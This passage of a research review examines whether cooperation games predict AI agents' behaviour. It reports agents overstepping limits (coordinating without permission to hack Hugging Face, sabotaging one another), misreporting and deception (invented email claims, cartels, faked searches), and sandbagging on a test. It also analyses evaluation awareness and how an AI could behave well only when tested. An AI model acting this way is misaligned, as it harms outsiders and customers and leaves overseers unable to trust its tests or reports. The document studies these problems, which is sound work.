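In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested coordinated without permission and hacked another company, Hugging Face (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). According to i24NEWS's *AI agents are learning to work together* (2026), the research organisation METR investigated and documented agents that gave up their own chance of finishing a task to help the group. One of them hesitated until others persuaded it.

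An agent that gives up its own success for its group is cooperative in exactly the sense the games measure. But this group was working against OpenAI and Hugging Face. A high cooperativeness score in a game would have correctly predicted how these agents treated one another, but anyone who took it as a sign of safety would have been badly wrong. Outside researchers could hardly have run such a game beforehand, because the main model involved was internal, according to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the same title.

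The reason for the sacrifices affects what a game would have shown. In the i24NEWS report, Or Rubin, a sociology researcher at Tel Aviv University, suggests that the agents may be too eager to please, that they may imitate self-sacrifice in human writing, or that their training may have rewarded shared success. An agent that gave way to pressure might keep its tokens in a game without messages, whereas one trained to put the group first would probably give them up unprompted. Anderson reports in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that OpenAI believes training agents to work under other agents made them more deferential, which gives some support to the third explanation.

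The same ambiguity appears in the story behind the prisoner's dilemma, where two suspects cooperate by keeping quiet to the police. In a workplace version, two agents check each other's faulty work. Each scores more by reporting the other's faults, but both score more if neither reports than if both do. Letting the faults pass is the cooperative move, so a model that always cooperates will never report them. The payoffs leave out the owner, who ends up with the faulty product.

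Agents can also work against one another while following their instructions. Anderson describes an Anthropic experiment in which agents received conflicting goals for a shared codebase, such as converting it to different programming languages. They tried to stop one another and sometimes escalated to sabotage. A model that scored as selfish in a game might do the same, but so might one that scored as cooperative, if it put its assignment ahead of the other agents.

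Agents that get on well with one another and with their owner can still harm people outside the team. While promoting their projects in the Village, Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails, most of which contained invented claims about partnerships or users. The emails served the goal Sage had set, at the expense of the people who received them.

Experiments could distinguish these loyalties by including someone who is worse off when the players cooperate. The Michigan study's public goods game would nearly do this if its score also counted contributions to the global pool.

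Anderson found almost no multi-agent tests in system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with their models. The exceptions were Vending Bench Arena, in which agents run competing businesses, and some basic tests for Claude Opus 5. In Vending Bench Arena, some Claude models lied and formed illegal cartels, in which sellers cooperate at their customers' expense. Anthropic attributed this to training in business and in resisting hostile agents, and the behaviour disappeared when it left that training out of Opus 4.8. A buyer who relied on a score from before that change would therefore have misjudged the next release.

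### What the logs would need to record

To measure cooperativeness in the field from records like these, researchers need to know what an agent could have done as well as what it did. The logs should include each request for help, whether the agent read it, what the agent would have given up by helping, and how it responded. A log of complaints alone, for example, would not distinguish the 62 DeepMind agents that never noticed the cheating from agents that knew about it and kept quiet.

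The logs should also record each agent's instructions, tools and memory at the time, along with any human intervention. Otherwise, readers could easily mistake a feature of the software for a trait of the model. For example, GPT-4.1 was among the most talkative agents in the Village, but AI Digest's *The AI Village in Numbers* attributes the differences in talkativeness mostly to connection speeds and the software around the models.

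An agent's private reasoning is useful but incomplete evidence of its motives. Sage searched 109,000 summaries of agents' reasoning and found 64 cases in which an agent said it would make something up and then did. Agents also made false claims without stating any intention to deceive, which this kind of search would miss.

Researchers therefore need independent records of what happened. Akkil and colleagues used a language model to look for deception in the towns, then checked its findings against the credit ledger and other logs. They could confirm only 12 of the 28 cases it flagged in the mixed town. Some of the others were true reports of theft or arson. Scoring agents on the unchecked flags would have penalised them for reporting misconduct, which the DeepMind objectors also did.

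Each record should also show who gained and who lost, and separately score how the agents treated each other, the people in charge and outsiders. Researchers would have to run fresh copies of a model in many separate groups to distinguish its disposition from its history.

Researchers should record game scores, and the predictions based on them, before the work starts. *AI Village Reacts to HuggingFace Incident* argues that observations in the Village could have predicted many features of the July incident. That may be true, but the argument appeared after the incident, when it was easy to pick out observations that fit.

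Some useful data already exist. AI Digest's *Interactive AI explainers* lists grants of $1,000 to $6,000 for analysing the Village's data, and Emergence AI has released logs from the runs it reported. Researchers could use those logs to test a prediction from the games. Since Gemini 3 Flash almost always met defection with defection, its agents should have attacked mainly those who had attacked them first. If they also attacked agents that hadn't attacked them, its play in the games was a poor guide to its behaviour in the town.

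## Can games be trusted when models may recognise them as tests?

Language models' training data almost certainly includes discussions of the prisoner's dilemma, and the models can often tell when they are being tested. Either could make a game a poor guide to how they behave on a job. Cecilia Elena Tilli makes both points in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, which also appeared on the forum LessWrong on 25 November 2025. She adds that the games are too simple, and that models may seem cooperative only because they are bad at pursuing goals. She would rather measure separate properties of agents, such as altruism, than run more prisoner's dilemma games.

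### Are the games too simple?

According to Tilli, a game's simplicity makes its results easy to interpret but hard to generalise. More realistic scenarios are harder to interpret because they demand more skill, so a bad outcome may come from weak reasoning rather than unwillingness to cooperate.

This is a reason for caution, but games can still be useful, because a test can predict behaviour it doesn't resemble. Brazilian fishers' contributions in a game predicted the mesh size of their nets, and withdrawals in the O-Ring game predicted the quality of reports in the study by Kumar and colleagues. Tilli's argument is stronger against using games as evidence of safety, because judging how advanced agents will behave in unfamiliar situations requires knowing why the game predicted anything.

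### Games the models already know

A model that recognises a famous game may repeat what it learned about the game from its training texts. Researchers can disguise the game, but this changes the wording, which can itself change a model's choices. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) therefore changed the payoffs too, so that the well-known result was no longer the profitable one.

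One of the games was the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split 100 points and the other accepts or rejects the offer. Normally, both get nothing if the responder rejects, so a responder who cares only about points should accept any offer. People reject about 16% of offers. In the altered version, a responder who rejects gets 40 points, so one who cares only about points should reject any offer below 40.

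Twelve open-weight models responded to a fixed series of offers between 10 and 50 points. Only the group's one reasoning model switched from rejecting to accepting at the right point. Two models moved part of the way towards it, two moved the wrong way, and three never had a clear switching point. Another had a clear switching point only in the altered version, where it switched at the point typical of people, as if it were reproducing the published result.

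The experiment offers only limited support for the worry about memory, because more models failed to respond properly to the payoffs than clearly followed the human result. The models tested were also small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, so the leading models may do better.

A model can also play well without recognising the game. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) disguised tic-tac-toe in several ways. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro consistently identified it in its reasoning, but other models could still play competently. This is only partly reassuring for cooperation games. A model cannot calculate how much it should care about the other player, as it can calculate the best move in tic-tac-toe, so it may rely more on what it has read.

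A game can still be a useful test when players recognise it. The Orma recognised the public goods game as a harambee, which may have made it a better guide to their daily lives. A model is more likely to recognise the game as an economics textbook exercise, which few jobs resemble.

### Cooperation by accident

If a model cooperates because it hasn't noticed that defecting has a higher payoff, it isn't being generous, and a later version that reasons better may stop cooperating. Tilli warns that such cooperation could falsely reassure people.

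This argument is weaker for recent models. Nearly all the models that Tewolde and colleagues told to maximise their points defected in one-round games, so they were responding to strategic facts. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) provides further evidence of this. Its nine models were told how similar their partner in a prisoner's dilemma was to them. Similarity can matter because a partner that reasons exactly as you do will probably make the same choice, and two cooperators score more than two defectors.

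The DeepSeek, Kimi and Gemma models switched sharply to full cooperation as their stated similarity to the other player rose, while Gemini and Grok changed more gradually. A GPT model defected at every level. Claude's behaviour is harder to explain: it cooperated 70% of the time at a similarity of 80% but never at the highest levels. These results suggest that games in which a model is told it is playing a copy of itself may overstate how much some models would cooperate with strangers.

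Agents can also coordinate because they share habits. Bin Tareaf had 24 agents meet in random pairs and try to agree on a name from a list of ten. They seemed to settle on one without negotiating, because they favoured the same names and saw the list in the same order. When each agent saw the list in its own order, seven of eight models still reached agreement, but took one and a half to two and a half times as long. The eighth no longer reached agreement reliably. Members of a working team often see different files and messages, so a game where everyone sees the same text may make coordination look easier than it is in a team.

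Even when an agent cooperates on purpose, we can't tell its motive from its score. Perrault and Wilder (2026) describe ways to find out in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*. Suppose an agent gives up some credits so that another agent can earn more. It may care about the other agent or expect a favour in return. Researchers can repeat the experiment but tell the agent that its partner will never learn what it did. If it then gives less, it was probably giving at least partly in the hope of a return.

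Another of their tests would set an agent's interests against those of its copy. An agent that helps the copy only because they share a goal should then stop helping, while one that cares about the group itself should continue.

Perrault and Wilder tried their approach in a simulation where each agent pays 10 credits a round for upkeep and shuts down if its balance falls below zero. They found that models cooperated for substantially different reasons, so two models with the same cooperation score could behave differently on a job where nobody can return a favour. But they also found that a new framing or role could change behaviour dramatically, and they expect results from one setting to be of limited use in predicting behaviour in another.

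### How often models notice a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. Researchers can look for it in the model's internal activity or written reasoning, or ask the model whether a transcript comes from a test.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) used the first method on six open-weight models, training simple classifiers on each model's internal activity to distinguish test prompts from prompts typical of real use. Given one prompt of each kind, each model's best classifier would pick out the test more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' internal activity therefore differs between the two kinds of prompt, but this doesn't show that the difference affects their behaviour.

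In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) used the other two methods on OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The table includes tests for scheming, where a model secretly pursues its own aims, and reward hacking, where it gets a good mark without properly doing the task. The researchers built the "simulated deployment" test from real conversations.

| Source of the transcript | Judged to be a test when a model was asked | Reasoning mentioned an alignment test | Reasoning discussed grading or oversight |
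|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT use | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Scheming tests | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Reward-hacking tests | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench (coding) | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 99.9% | 0% | 1.5% |

The figures near 100% measure how easy the tests are to spot, not how often GPT-5.2 noticed them while working. A separate copy of the model was told to read each transcript afterwards and decide whether it was a test. It relied largely on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions. A game with a tripling rule and a request for a single number is probably just as easy to spot. The last two columns come closer to what the model was thinking during the task, but they leave out any suspicion it didn't write down.

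None of the tests in the table is a cooperation game. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), a post on OpenAI's alignment research blog, Schoen and Nitishinskaya included a repeated prisoner's dilemma among the alignment tests they gave to o3. Over a stage of training meant to improve the model's abilities, the share of these test runs in which it mentioned an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although this stage included no such tests. These figures are averages over several tests, so the rate in the prisoner's dilemma could be quite different.

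### Does noticing a test change what a model does?

Recognising a test sometimes changes how a model behaves. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, reprint Claude 3.7's reasoning during a biology exam. The model had read that a high score would prevent its deployment, and it planned to give wrong answers. It then reasoned that the situation looked like a test of ethics, and submitted correct answers. Schoen and Nitishinskaya cite earlier work which found that o3's remarks about tests influenced how often it misbehaved.

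*Trilemma* (2026), by contrast, found that at least some models deceived others at a similar rate whether or not they suspected a test. In its simulations, agents acted for five employees and had to choose between honesty, keeping secrets and finishing their task. About a quarter of the agents (90 of 350) suspected a test.

Recognising a test may also push models in different directions. Schoen and Nitishinskaya point out that a model can correctly recognise a test and still be wrong about what it rewards. In a prisoner's dilemma, one model might assume that the examiner wants kindness, while another might assume that the right answer is the textbook one, to defect.

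Recognising tests could reverse how two models rank. Suppose, for illustration, that model A cooperates in 90% of rounds when it suspects a test and 40% when it doesn't, while model B cooperates in 60% either way. If A suspects a test in 60% of its games, it scores 70% (0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 40%) and ranks above B. On a job where A almost never suspects a test, its rate falls to about 40%, well below B's 60%.

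Runs in which a model mentions a test may differ in other ways from runs in which it doesn't, so comparing them isn't enough to find these two rates. In *Trilemma*, agents acting for an employee called Dan suspected a test in 26 of 70 runs, while agents acting for Mary did so in 11 of 70. If the two jobs also offer different temptations, a difference in behaviour could come from the job rather than from suspicion of a test. A better experiment would add or remove signs of a test while keeping the job and the payoffs the same.

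### When a model wants to pass

Tests would be least informative about an AI that behaved well in them in order to misbehave later. Kovařík and colleagues use a simple mathematical model to study when tests would still work on such an AI. In their model, a developer runs 1,000 tests, releases the AI only if it never misbehaves in them, and then uses it 10,000 times.

An AI that misbehaved at random 1% of the time would pass all of 1,000 tests with a probability of 0.99<sup>1000</sup>, or about 1 in 23,000. But an AI that always recognised the tests could pass them all however often it misbehaved after release, so passing would be no evidence that it was safe.

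If the AI can't tell a test from real use, it has to misbehave with the same probability, *p*, in both. Suppose each act of misbehaviour after release is worth 1 to it and everything else is worth nothing. It then chooses *p* to maximise

(1 − *p*)<sup>1000</sup> × 10,000*p*.

The AI's best choice is *p* = 1/1,001. It then has about a 37% chance of passing the tests, and if it passes, it misbehaves about ten times in 10,000 uses, so the tests limit the damage even when they don't catch it. The mathematics also implies that the AI would never misbehave if behaving well after release were worth more than a thousandth as much to it as misbehaving.

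A more awkward case is an AI that usually can't tell whether it is being tested, but sometimes sees a clue that could only appear in real use. If such clues are common enough, its best plan is to behave well until it sees one. More tests don't help, because the clue never appears in them. An agent that cooperated until the stakes were unmistakably real would likewise look cooperative in any number of commons games.

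Kovařík and colleagues offer these calculations as basic illustrations, and the calculations don't show that any current model plays cooperation games this way. But they show that repeating a recognisable game a thousand times can make a score more precise without making it a better predictor of how a model behaves in real work.

### Tests built from real use

Developers can make a test harder to recognise by building it from real conversations. Williams and colleagues took ChatGPT conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user's message and had a new model write the next reply. They counted how often the new model misbehaved in these replies and compared this forecast with how often it misbehaved after release. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

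When the frequency of a type of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases, the forecasts got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases. Predictions based on a standard set of difficult prompts were right in seven.

The forecasts did less well against a simple rule that assumes the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the previous one. For GPT-5.4, they beat the rule in 11 of 20 categories and were no better overall. The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, which they may be able to reduce.

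Because outsiders can't use ChatGPT's private conversations, Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tested OpenAI models on public ones from 2023 and 2024. They ranked the models by how often each misbehaved in the test and, separately, in real use. The two rankings had an average correlation of 0.57, so the test ranked the models moderately well. But errors were about 37 times as large for the types of misbehaviour most relevant to agents, such as misrepresenting finished work.

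The same method could measure cooperation. A developer could search the records of real agent teams for moments when a colleague asks for help or the shared budget is nearly gone. The developer would keep the record up to that moment, put a new model in the agent's place and see what the model does next. After release, the developer would check how often the model helps or limits its use of the budget in similar situations. None of the 20 categories for GPT-5.4 covers how agents treat one another, so the developer would have to define and check new ones.

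Agents also need files and tools that respond to them. Williams and colleagues had another language model simulate the tools for coding agents, using the original records and the code as it was at the time. A model shown a real and a simulated transcript mistook the simulated one for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the simulator did not have the records and code, this happened only 11.6% of the time.

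A harder problem is that cooperation depends on how others will respond later. The main forecasts covered one reply at a time, but an agent may help today because a colleague will return the favour tomorrow. The saved history also comes from the older model. If that model was generous, its colleagues may have been generous in return, so the new model starts with generous partners who might never have treated it that way based on its own behaviour. A developer would need to run the simulation for many steps and let the other agents respond freely.

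### Measuring one property at a time

Tilli proposes breaking cooperation down into properties that researchers can study separately. These include altruism, keeping commitments even when doing so is disadvantageous, and modelling what others want and how they will respond. Researchers would first find out how a property affects groups of agents, then measure how strongly a particular model has it.

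Philosophers call the habit of asking "What if everyone did this?" universalisation. In the earlier commons game with ten players, someone who takes ten tokens while the others take none earns 37 points instead of 30. If everyone took ten, each player would earn 10 points, so a player who universalises takes nothing and aims for 30.

Evidence for the first step comes from GovSim, a simulation in which language-model agents share a limited resource. As Tilli notes, Piatti and colleagues found in 2024 that agents used the resource more sustainably when they considered this question. The first step should establish that changing the property changes the group's outcome, and this experiment illustrates such a result, though its models are now old.

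The second step would test whether a model considers, without a reminder, what would happen if everyone acted as it does. Researchers could ask an agent how many jobs it wants to run per hour on a server that can handle 100, and vary the number of other agents using it. A model that reasons this way should ask for no more than 50 jobs when two agents share the server, 10 when ten do, and 2 when fifty do. Similar tasks could involve storage space or a colleague's time. Using many ordinary tasks makes the result depend less on one wording, and Tilli expects at least some of them to be hard to recognise as tests.

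The two steps don't necessarily combine. Telling a model to consider a question may affect it differently from its own habit of considering it. The benefit may also be limited to the simulation. In the Michigan study, this was nearly the case for the theory-of-mind prompt, which changed play in the games more than it changed the reports. Universalisation also doesn't help with every kind of cooperation. If two programmers' agents ask what would happen if everyone merged the code, or if nobody did, both outcomes are bad, and neither agent learns which of them should merge it.

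A score for a single property is still a laboratory measure, so researchers must check whether it predicts behaviour elsewhere. Tilli accepts much of this. She would keep simulations of whole scenarios to test whether groups with particular properties behave as expected, and she worries that a missing or badly defined property could make earlier results obsolete. But she objects to using the scenarios themselves as the measure of cooperativeness.

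Checking the predictions would be a large job because a property can help or harm depending on which others accompany it. For example, DeepSeek-V3.2's willingness to act against a suspected saboteur would have been useful in the AI Village if the model had been better at judging who was guilty. Tilli lists 27 properties, which form 351 pairs, and she says the list is not exhaustive. A comparison across 41 models couldn't separate so many effects, so researchers would have to change one or two properties at a time within the same model and observe what happens to its team.
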